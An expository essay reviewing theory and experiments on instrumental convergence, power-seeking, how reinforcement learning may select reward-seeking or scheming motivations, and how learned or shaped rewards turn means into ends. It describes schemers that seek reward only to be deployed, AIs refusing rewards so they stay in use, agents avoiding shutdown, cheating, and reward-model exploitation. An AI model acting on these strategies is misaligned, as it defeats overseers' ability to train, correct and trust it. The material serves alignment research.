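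Suppose the company's software agent needs to buy some material, and suppliers' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each quote costs 4 to obtain. If the best price so far is x, one more quote saves x²/200 on average. That exceeds the cost of the quote only when x is above about 28, so the agent should stop at the first price below 28. This takes 3.5 quotes on average, but it may take one or ten, because the right number depends on the prices the agent has already found.

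If the same quote serves five purchases of equal size, each saving is five times as large, so the agent should hold out for a price below about 13, which takes 7.9 quotes on average. This is only a little over twice as much searching as a single purchase justifies, so the searching per purchase falls by more than half.

### Theorems about taking resources

The growth model assumes that capacity helps with every objective. Researchers who study power-seeking in AI have tried to prove, without assuming much about an agent's goals, that resources or options will be useful to it. Some of their results bear on how much of a means an agent will want, but most concern how many agents will want more of it.

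*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. An agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the sum, so it is one agent with many objectives. Resources from one region can allow further actions in others. Some ways of getting resources are "cheap lunches", which use resources but later return them, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them.

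The main theorem in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" compares how much a region's resources would let an agent improve things elsewhere with the most the agent could gain or lose from the state of the region itself. If the improvement elsewhere is larger, and the agent can collect the resources through a "cheap lunch" (actions that return more resources than they use) that fits with its other plans, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. Suppose timber from a forest would raise the agent's score elsewhere from 50 to 58, a gain of 8 points. If the condition of the forest matters to the agent by at most 5 points, it will take timber, but if it matters by up to 10, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem shows when the resources outweigh the agent's interest in the region, but it establishes only that the agent performs at least one action that brings in new resources,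 which might mean taking one tree or all of them.

In the Bit Universe, a worked example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives one region no weight, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

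This example has no deadline and no diminishing returns. Only the final state counts, and each unit of energy can improve another bit until the 0s run out. If the other regions had only three 0s between them, the agent would have no use for a fourth unit of energy. The example also shows that the objectives' weights alone don't determine which one the agent takes resources from. To change a 0 in its most important region, the agent might burn a 1 in its least important one. But it may do better to burn a 0 in a region of middling importance, since that 0 contributes nothing where it is.

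### How many goals favour an option, and by how much

Turner and colleagues use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards attach to states. They define a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, on average over possible reward functions, if it followed the best policy for each. They leave out the reward for the starting state and rescale the average so that it doesn't grow with the length of the future. They then ask which actions are optimal for most goals, and define "most" by taking a reward function and counting all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states.

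Suppose an agent can enter either of two regions but can't reach one from the other. If the first contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second, then at least as many ways of reassigning rewards among states favour the first as favour the second. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour staying on, at least for agents that maximise long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, a player that avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of endings, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

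The proportion of goals that favour an option does not determine how much better that option is on average. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms, choose a state in it and stay there. Each goal gives every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If one room has two states and the other has one, the larger room contains the best state for two-thirds of goals. Its best state is worth 0.67 on average, against 0.50 for the single state in the other room. If the rooms instead have 200 and 100 states, the larger room still contains the best state for two-thirds of goals, but the averages are 0.995 and 0.990, so its average advantage falls from 0.17 to 0.005.

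Turner and colleagues note a related gap between their two measures, power and the count of goals. In one of their environments, going to the state with more power is a detour for most reward functions. Power is an average, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it, while the other measure counts every goal equally. They leave open whether more symmetries in an environment make the incentive stronger, and they only conjecture that agents which give nearly full weight to the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

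Tarsney's three grades of convergence also describe how often agents choose something. He imagines an agent with random goals choosing between two situations, one of which ranks higher on a proposed instrumental goal. The goal is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to. A 50.1% chance of choosing the higher-ranked situation would count as strict convergence.

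Tarsney represents what an agent can bring about in a situation as a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, a preference for it is strictly convergent. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more of an all-purpose resource might, the preference is absolutely convergent. An agent with random goals would then accept some risk to get it, but the acceptable risk may be tiny. If the extra resource raises expected utility from 0.50 to 0.51, and failure has a utility of 0, the agent should accept at most a 2% chance of failure.

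Tarsney doubts that options can be usefully ranked by power, because of a proof that no complete ranking can predict every choice. With ten possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is content with the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Which option gives more useful power depends on which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost every goal. He makes no general claim about how much more likely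 agents are to choose greater power.

### Which goals to count

Gallow separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To find out what an agent would pursue, he gives it random desires over complete ways the world could be. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

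The bias towards having more choices later can be large. Suppose improving its technology gives an agent 99 possible plans, refusing leaves it with one, and each plan leads to a different outcome. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent improves its technology 99 times out of 100. Yet given any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow replies that having more choices later isn't the same as having more resources, though the two may coincide in a particular decision.

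In an online discussion of a draft, a reader suggested that most agents with random goals would gather power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident of this. The growth model seems to support the reader, but it assumes that only the spending matters to the agent. In Gallow's framework, the agent can also have desires about the building phase, and a desire for no factories in the first 18 periods is as likely as a desire for many. Gallow accepts that critics may object to his way of spreading probability over desires, and asks which distribution he should use instead.

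The assumed distribution of rewards affects the probabilities even in a very small environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can follow one of three courses. If each state's reward is either 0 or 1 with equal chance, the first course is best with probability 10/24, or about 42%. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is 50% for an agent that cares only about the next step and falls towards 33%, no better than chance, as the agent becomes more patient. The work poses the open question of how to relate the "degree" of convergence to the spread of optimal policies.

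### From possible goals to one agent's objectives

An average over possible goals has the same form as a weighted sum over one agent's objectives. If goal i has probability pᵢ and the best policy for it would earn Vᵢ, the average is p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ. If an agent's weights on its n objectives replace the probabilities, the sum looks like the value of a situation to that agent.

But each term assumes a different policy. Suppose a key opens either of two doors but breaks after one use. There are two equally likely goals, and each door leads to something worth 1 under a different goal. An agent with only one of these goals would open the door that serves it, so the key is worth 1 on average. A single agent with both goals, each with a weight of one half, can open only one door, so the key is worth 0.5 to it. If the key didn't break, it would be worth 1 in both cases. The average over goals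 is the right value for a non-rival means, which can serve one goal and still be available for the others, but it is too high for a rival one. Laroche and colleagues' Pac-Boy agent stayed in the middle of its maze because of the same mistake.

An objective that power would harm also has a different effect when one agent has many objectives than when we are unsure which objective an agent has. When we are unsure, that objective is only one possibility, and most of the others may still favour power. A single agent with all of the objectives has to subtract the harm, like the agent that cared about forests. If power adds 0.1 to each of nine objectives and takes 2 from a tenth, nine out of ten agents with one objective each would seek it, but an agent with all ten would lose 1.1 points and should refuse it.

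In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this kind of case to criticize the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis combines the claim that some means would help with many goals and the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those means. The argument for disempowerment also requires a third claim, that agents will pursue those means to a catastrophic degree. He finds that the leading arguments don't establish this third claim.

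Thorstad also objects to counting reassignments of rewards. Suppose a designer replaces the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it over staying in either of two ordinary rooms. If a clever agent would see that all these states are much alike, then the number of states doesn't show what the agent wants, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. An agent acts on the values it has, and Thorstad doubts that a well-trained agent could easily have ended up with a random rearrangement of them.

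This objection matters less for an agent whose five tasks we know, because we can calculate what a means is worth to those tasks. Whether its scruples will hold it back depends on whether it is prone to what Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", which means valuing achievable gains so highly that they outweigh the harm of disempowering people. He thinks errors in training may leave AI systems somewhat misaligned, but that nobody has shown the misalignment is likely to go this far. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o refused, when asked, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That answer shows the model recognized the problem, but not how it would act with real power.

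The growth model shows how swamping could happen. Building for 18 periods raises the agent's total from 20 points to about 16,200, so a scruple worth 1,000 points would not stop it. If instead each doubling of spending adds one point per period, an 8,100-fold increase in capacity adds only about 13 points in each of the last two periods, and the same scruple would easily stop the agent. How far the agent goes therefore depends mainly on how quickly the returns to its objectives diminish.

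## How training can favour a strategy that pays in every task

A trained agent can put much effort into a shared subgoal without working out how useful the subgoal is. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the agent did before a reward arrived. Suppose the company trains its software agent on 60 kinds of office work. Reading the records first helps with all 60, so training on each kind strengthens that habit, while rounding prices to the nearest ten helps only with pricing. After training, the agent may begin every job by reading the records, even when the job doesn't need them.

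Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as selection on *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. A pattern's influence depends on how much it changes the AI's actions and in how many situations. For example, a circuit might make a robot more likely to reach for rubbish when it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training increases the circuit's influence. The model predicts that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads to the pattern being selected, though what the AI was like before this training also matters.

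Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions the AI believes will bring about a certain outcome. A motivation can gain influence even if training doesn't reward that outcome, as long as the outcome and the reward usually occur together. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that wants a high number in the training logs. The logged number has no effect on training, but if the AI's best way to raise it is to pass the tests, the reward rises as well and training strengthens the motivation. Training no longer does so if the AI can edit the logs directly.

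They then consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model, and describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something similarly close to the selection process. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and seeks reward so that its developers will deploy it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrow motivations that together earn full reward, perhaps by passing faulty tests in one place and pleasing the grader in another. All three may behave almost identically in training, even though the schemer values reward only as a means to its long-run goal.

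Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might come to want any of several things closely tied to selection, such as high reward for the whole episode, high return on each separate action, or influence over what the AI does once it is in use. Developers could tell some of these apart by honestly offering the AI a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. An AI that wants reward would accept, even knowing that the developers may then retrain it, while one that wants influence would refuse the offer so that it stays in use.

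Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to work against kludges. None of a kludge's narrow motivations fits a new task, but a general motivation already applies, so training reinforces it again. They compare this to language models learning general patterns instead of memorising texts. A kludge could still survive if developers use only a few reward functions, since one narrow motivation for each would then be enough.

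### A toy model with many tasks

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, turns this argument into a mathematical model. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as an AI that habitually reasons about wanting reward, whether as an end or as a means, and acts accordingly. The model sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking or not. If p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, G is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest, then

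expected reward = p × G + (1 − p) × L

The essay calls G the reward-seeking skill and L the *local skill*, which comes from habits that suit one task. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and change during training. For a single task and ordinary policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises expected reward, the growth rules take this form:

growth in the log-odds of p = p(1 − p)(G − L)

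growth in the log-odds of G = a × p × G(1 − G)

growth in the log-odds of L = b × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The first rule makes reward-seeking spread only while it earns more than the local habits, and slowly while it is rare. The other two make the AI better at whatever it practises, at speeds a and b, which the essay calls learnabilities. Reward-seeking may start out rare but earn more, and while it spreads, the local skill improves and the gap between them closes. On a single task, reward-seeking can come out ahead if it has an early lead in reward and the local skill improves slowly enough, or if it has no lead but improves so fast that it soon gets one.

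Training on one task can also affect others. If there are N similar tasks, and a fraction c of each task's effect carries over to every other task, the growth rate is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. The tendency to seek reward and the two skills can each have a different c.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts always earn 1, but only 1% of attempts are of this kind at first. The local skill starts at 0.5 and b is 1. Half of the effect on reward-seeking carries over between tasks, while local skills don't carry over at all. We can then ask how common reward-seeking is when the local skill reaches 0.95 and the gap has nearly closed:

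| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that are reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 52 | 57% |
| 55 | 99.5% |

The figures come from combining the first and third rules. If f(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − 1/x, then f(p) rises 1 + (N − 1)c times as much as f(L). When the local skill goes from 0.5 to 0.95, f(L) rises by 3.89. For reward-seeking to go from 1% to half of all attempts, f(p) has to rise by 102.6, about 26 times as much. That requires 52 tasks.

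*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the *critical diversity*. In the example, the threshold is 516 tasks if reward-seeking starts at 0.1% and 5,142 if it starts at 0.01%. A strategy that starts ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many tasks. Enough tasks will make the general strategy dominant, however rare it is at first. The essay reports a similar relationship, which is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

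But this conclusion is very sensitive to the assumption that local skills don't carry over. If they carried over as well as reward-seeking does, both would speed up equally, and reward-seeking would still be at 1.04% of attempts when the local skill reached 0.95, however many tasks there were. Even a carry-over of 0.02 between local skills would keep reward-seeking below half at that point, because f(p) could then rise at most 25 times as much as f(L), and it needs to rise about 26 times as much. If training continued until the local skill reached 0.96, enough tasks could still take reward-seeking past half. These tasks are all alike, however. In the essay's simulations of up to 10,000 tasks that differ from each other, a milder condition was enough for reward-seeking to become more common as tasks were added. It had to be more successful on average than the direct skills and carry over at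 least as well.

The author calls several of the model's assumptions strong and unrealistic. The model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, represents the tendency to seek reward with a single number, and adds up the effects from different tasks. It also assumes that progress in the local skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts, although an AI that reasons about its grader still has to write working code. The author expects that reward-seeking would be easier to reach if local habits also helped those attempts. To test the model, the author proposes fine-tuning language models to have a known starting share of reward-seeking attempts and a known gap in skill, then checking whether reward-seeking grows as predicted.

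In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that the model ignores the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill, training should improve that skill directly instead of adding a layer of reasoning. Another objection was that arithmetic probably carries over well between tasks too, as does most abstract reasoning, yet nobody would call arithmetic reward-seeking, and developers want their models to learn abstract reasoning. So the breadth of a trait can help to explain why it spreads, but doesn't show that the trait is harmful. Arithmetic also complicates the model's predictions, because it belongs with the skills of an AI that isn't reward-seeking. If those skills carry over at a rate of even 0.02, reward-seeking in the example never passes half before the local skill reaches 0.95, however many tasks there are.

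### Larger models and measured training runs

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which gives a quantitative account of the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues want to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements that people on different sides can check. They tested the framework on a range of training pipelines and models.

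Adding tasks usually means adding training, but the toy model suggests that variety could have its own effect even when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose developers run 6,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a local habit and a general strategy both get the benefit of 6,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over 60 tasks, each local habit gets only 100. A general strategy that carries over between tasks at a rate of 0.5 gets those 100 plus half of the other 5,900, for a total of 3,050. Spreading the attempts therefore cuts the general strategy's training by about half and each local habit's by more than 98%.

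The toy model assumes that training on one task affects others, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives such an effect from the equations for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The change in a response's probability depends on its current probability multiplied by a sum over other responses, including responses to other prompts. Each response in the sum is weighted by its probability, its advantage in reward, and a term that measures how strongly training on it affects the first response. A strategy that appears in responses to many prompts can therefore gain from all of them if this last term is positive and large. The size of the term has to be measured for each strategy.

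Some measurements from real training support the idea that a trait's starting frequency and its advantage in reward together determine whether it spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed an equation of this type from population genetics. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the equation predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. With the same constant and measurements made before training, it also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions. This is good evidence for the basic equation, but it doesn't show that variety in the tasks helped any trait to spread.

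Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that it increased over one training run of o3, but vigji (2026) could not replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

### What the agent was like at the start

When two general strategies both earn reward in every task, breadth doesn't determine which one training favours. The research group Geodesic studied such ties in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. In its model of a single task, the push that training gives a strategy is the strategy's share of attempts multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose 30% of attempts use strategy A, 10% use strategy B, and both earn 1, while the other 60% earn nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. But the push is 0.18 for A and 0.06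 for B. After one full-sized step, A is 3.4 times as common as B instead of 3 times, and its lead keeps growing until it dominates.

Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for any number of fixed strategies. Under idealised, continuous training, strategies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear, and among those that earn the maximum, whichever starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. Real training uses a limited sample of attempts at each step, and Geodesic's simulations show that luck in the first few samples can determine which strategy comes to dominate, even when the strategies start out equally common.

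A strategy that starts out more common can also hold back a higher-scoring one for a long time. Geodesic considers an AI that gets an average reward of 0.8 for honest work or 1 for cheating. If 30% of attempts are honest, 1% cheat and the rest fail, training at first pushes the AI towards honest work 22 times as strongly as towards cheating. Once nearly all attempts are honest, cheating still has a small advantage, and it takes over with enough further training.

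How often a model uses a general strategy at the start of training can matter as much as the number of tasks the strategy helps with. A language model probably tends to consult the documents it has before answering, even without reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, a general strategy that starts in 20% of attempts needs only two tasks to reach half. Information gathering could therefore become dominant in training that covers far too few tasks for reasoning about the grader to become dominant.

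The order of training stages also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Agents gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object, and another 96 also went through a second stage with its own goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

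Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents valued that feature more than if only the second goal had it. They valued the second goal's other feature much less than when the goals had nothing in common. An agent that already pursues red things can find a red ring without learning much about rings.

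This is close to what the behavioral selection model predicts, since the feature common to both tasks gains value and slows the learning of features specific to one task. But the shared feature was part of the goal object, and the agents didn't have to obtain it first to reach something else. Brown and Young explain the results with a method they call *latent policy gradients*, which represents an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. This lets Brown and Young predict behaviour in new mazes from the training history. The method also worked for types of training history they hadn't used to fit it.

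### Whether a habit becomes a value

An agent can use a strategy in every task and still give it only derived weight. The company's agent might read the records in all 60 kinds of work, yet stop reading them as soon as it has no work to do. *Physics of RL* counts an AI as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so its model can't be used to predict which of the two will result. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes reward as strengthening the motivation behind a successful behaviour, at the expense of other motivations the AI might have acted on. If two motivations lead to the same behaviour, the reward doesn't favour either.

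Mallen and Shlegeris suggest one way that a means could turn into an end. A schemer has to reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If reward always serves that goal during training, the AI never has to stop seeking it, and may gradually lose the ability to make that exception. It would then seek reward for its own sake. Redwood Research makes the same argument for fitness-seekers in general. In the same way, the company's agent might lose the step where it checks whether the records will help.

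Disuse alone may not be enough to remove the check, however. If an agent that makes the check and one that doesn't get the same reward, neither has an advantage, and in Geodesic's model whichever was more common at the start prevails. That could well be the agent that makes the check. For the check to disappear reliably, it has to have a drawback, such as taking extra time or using capacity that the network could use for other purposes. Mallen and Shlegeris list a preference for faster and simpler computation among the factors that may shape motivations, but how strong it is in practice is an open question.

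Training can also reward the check. Suppose reading the records adds 0.2 to the reward in 95 of every 100 training tasks, and in the other five it wastes time, which lowers the reward by 0.1. An agent that always reads gains 0.185 per task on average, and one that reads only when it helps gains 0.19. Being able to tell when reading helps therefore adds just 0.005 per task, and if the extra reasoning reduces the reward by more than that, training will favour the agent that always reads. If reading helped in only half of the tasks, the same ability would add 0.05. An agent therefore gets very little practice in recognising when a step is useless if that step helps in nearly every task.

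Richard Ngo expects learned agents to blur means and ends in this way, so that strategies they rely on for long enough become values. Critics reply that agents usually drop subgoals that have become useless, as people do all the time. This reply is strong for an agent that still represents the reason for its subgoal, or that keeps learning after the subgoal stops being useful. It is weaker for an agent that has only learned to act in a certain way in certain situations and whose training has ended, because that agent has no reason to reconsider and gets no reward signal to correct it.

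Another reply to Ngo is that a more rational agent would foresee the drift and prevent it, because an agent that comes to value its means will do less for its original ends. But doing this during training requires the agent to understand how training changes it. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one participant argues that an AI can protect its goals from reinforcement learning only by reasoning explicitly about the reward process and acting on its conclusions. Such an agent would practise that reasoning in every task, and so strengthen the habit that may displace its goals. It might still succeed if it noticed the danger while it still remembered why it wanted the reward.

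## When a learned reward records means as ends

An agent can form habits that outlast their purpose even when training rewards only finished work. Often, though, the reward itself is wrong. Developers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they write an approximate one or train a reward model on people's choices. Such a *proxy reward* may give points for a useful step as well as for the result. If the company's proxy gives its software agent points for every record the agent reads, reading becomes one of the agent's objectives, and it has a reason to keep reading after the company cancels all five tasks. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments even a small error of this kind makes an agent give up the result altogether.

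### Mixing reward with value

Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, which here means how much more than the long-run average an agent starting there can expect to collect in total if it follows the best policy. A proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant added to every state,

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the *degree of conflation*. At 1, the proxy is simply the value function. They ignore the scale and the constant because neither affects which policy earns the most.

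The example has three states. In the *common state* the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε, so it waits 1/ε steps on average. It then reaches the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, where it earns M points and returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

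Suppose M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns a true reward of 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 1 point instead of −1. A full cycle then earns 21 points under the proxy, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. The terminal goal is only one move away and earns 20 times as much under the proxy, but collecting those points sends the agent back to another wait of 100 steps on average.

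With an average wait of 15 steps, the same proxy does no harm. The cycle takes 17 steps and earns about 1.24 per step under the proxy, which is more than staying earns. For these rewards, staying earns more only if the average wait is longer than 19 steps.

| Average wait | True reward per step, full cycle | Proxy reward per step, full cycle | Proxy reward per step, staying | Degree of conflation above which staying wins |
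|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1 | 12.6% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 1 | 5.1% |

The last column uses the formula for r̂. With a wait of 100 steps, the instrumental goal's value is 18.6 points higher than the common state's. Mixing in 10% of that value turns a reward of −1 into about 1.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, makes staying the best policy under the proxy if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their proof covers any degree of at least β if M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3. For 10% conflation, that means M above 900 and a wait of more than 30 steps. The table shows that much smaller numbers can be enough, but with M at 20, conflation below 5% does no harm however long the wait.

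The theorem also assumes an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present. In the example with a 100-step wait, an agent that counts each step 5% less than the one before would still take the 20 points, but one that discounts by only 1% per step would stay.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in other environments where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states, and where some high-value states are easy to revisit but have well below average reward themselves. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder that is rewarded for each short period in which a patient resists washing their hands. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist can earn more by prompting short abstentions forever. In another example, people want an agent to shut down, and the proxy reward gives it credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent may then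 stay on to keep taking those steps.

### Why choices don't show which goals are means

A common way to learn a reward is to show someone two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and then fit a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher totals. People also judge a clip by what it will lead to, which this method ignores. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who judges clips of chess games and cares only about winning. This person will often prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, so the learned function may reward capturing queens as an end in itself.

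Marklund and Van Roy instead suppose that people score a clip by its reward plus their own estimate of the value of its last state. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose this way and the learner assumes they don't, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant, a conflation of 100%. In their theorem, each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same for both, so the person's preference depends only on the values of the states where the moves end. The learner's model has no term for value, so the learner attributes the whole difference to reward.

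This requires unlimited data and comparisons that connect every state to every other, directly or through a chain. The probability of choosing one clip over another must also be a logistic function of the difference in their scores. If people also estimate value correctly, the agent in the three-state example stops at the instrumental goal even with a wait of 15 steps, provided M is above about 1.08. Nobody in this case is mistaken about how the world works, so the error comes entirely from how the learner interprets the choices. With longer clips, which show more of the reward itself, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value.

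A learner with a better model of choice can separate means from ends. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so they valued all the corners highly. From each person's choices, the learner estimated each state's reward and value separately. It recovered the same reward function from both people, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. But the simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, which real people may not do.

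Learning was slower when value had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels out. The company could use this to find out whether a manager wants its agent to read records for their own sake. It could show her two runs that end with the same knowledge and finished documents, one with twice as much reading. If she doesn't prefer the longer run, reading is probably only a means for her.

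### An agent stuck on a ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games using rewards learned from clips less than two seconds long. They also froze some of the finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, the new agents learned to exploit flaws in the frozen models, and so did much worse than agents trained while labelling continued.

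One of these games was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder. The agent stays at the top rung indefinitely and never finishes the level. In Private Eye, another agent walks back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

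The ladder fits the two properties well, since the agent can stand on it indefinitely but can finish the level only once. It is weaker evidence that people's foresight causes the error, because in most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program that doesn't look ahead chose between clips according to the game's own reward. The reward model may have credited the ladder because clips that contain a reward also show the moments just before it. In some runs, the program also automatically preferred clips from expert demonstrations to clips from the agent's early play, which could have added reward to any place that experts pass through.

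The runs with human labellers fit the explanation better. Ibarz and colleagues told the labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the labellers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. They meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences produced "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, annotators could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common. Continued labelling is therefore a substantial answer to the worry about conflation, at least where the failure is easy to see, as when a player stands on a ladder and gets nowhere. But an agent that reads too many records may look diligent, and a labeller who likes thorough research may keep rewarding it.

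### How to reward progress safely

Rewards that come only at the end of a long task give an agent little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what happened. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. (Marklund and colleagues say that it circled the goal.)

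Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. They give each state a number, called its *potential*, and reward the agent for the change in potential when it moves. Klassen compares the two kinds of bonus on a row of states leading to a goal. Suppose the first three have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the agent goes from the first to the third and back.

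| Move | Bonus for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| First state to second | +3 | +3 |
| Second to third | +3 | +3 |
| Third back to second | 0 | −3 |
| Second back to first | 0 | −3 |
| Round trip | +6 | 0 |

Each move subtracts 1 point, so the round trip earns 2 points with the progress bonus and loses 4 with the potential. In Klassen's version, going straight to the goal earns 106 points with the progress bonus, so 54 round trips earn more. With the potential, round trips never help, because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. The bonuses around any closed loop therefore add up to zero.

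If each later step counts for only γ times as much as the one before, the bonus must be γ times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential. Over an endless run, the bonuses' total then depends only on where the agent started, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from changes of scale, any other added reward may change the best policy in some environment.

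A good potential can contain the same information that is harmful as a reward. Klassen notes that the value function would be the ideal potential because it would make learning easy. In the three-state example with a wait of 100 steps, this potential adds 18.6 points for reaching the instrumental goal and 1.2 for moving on to the terminal goal, then subtracts 19.8 on the return to the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal brings no further bonus, so it still earns −1 per step, and the full cycle still earns 0.19.

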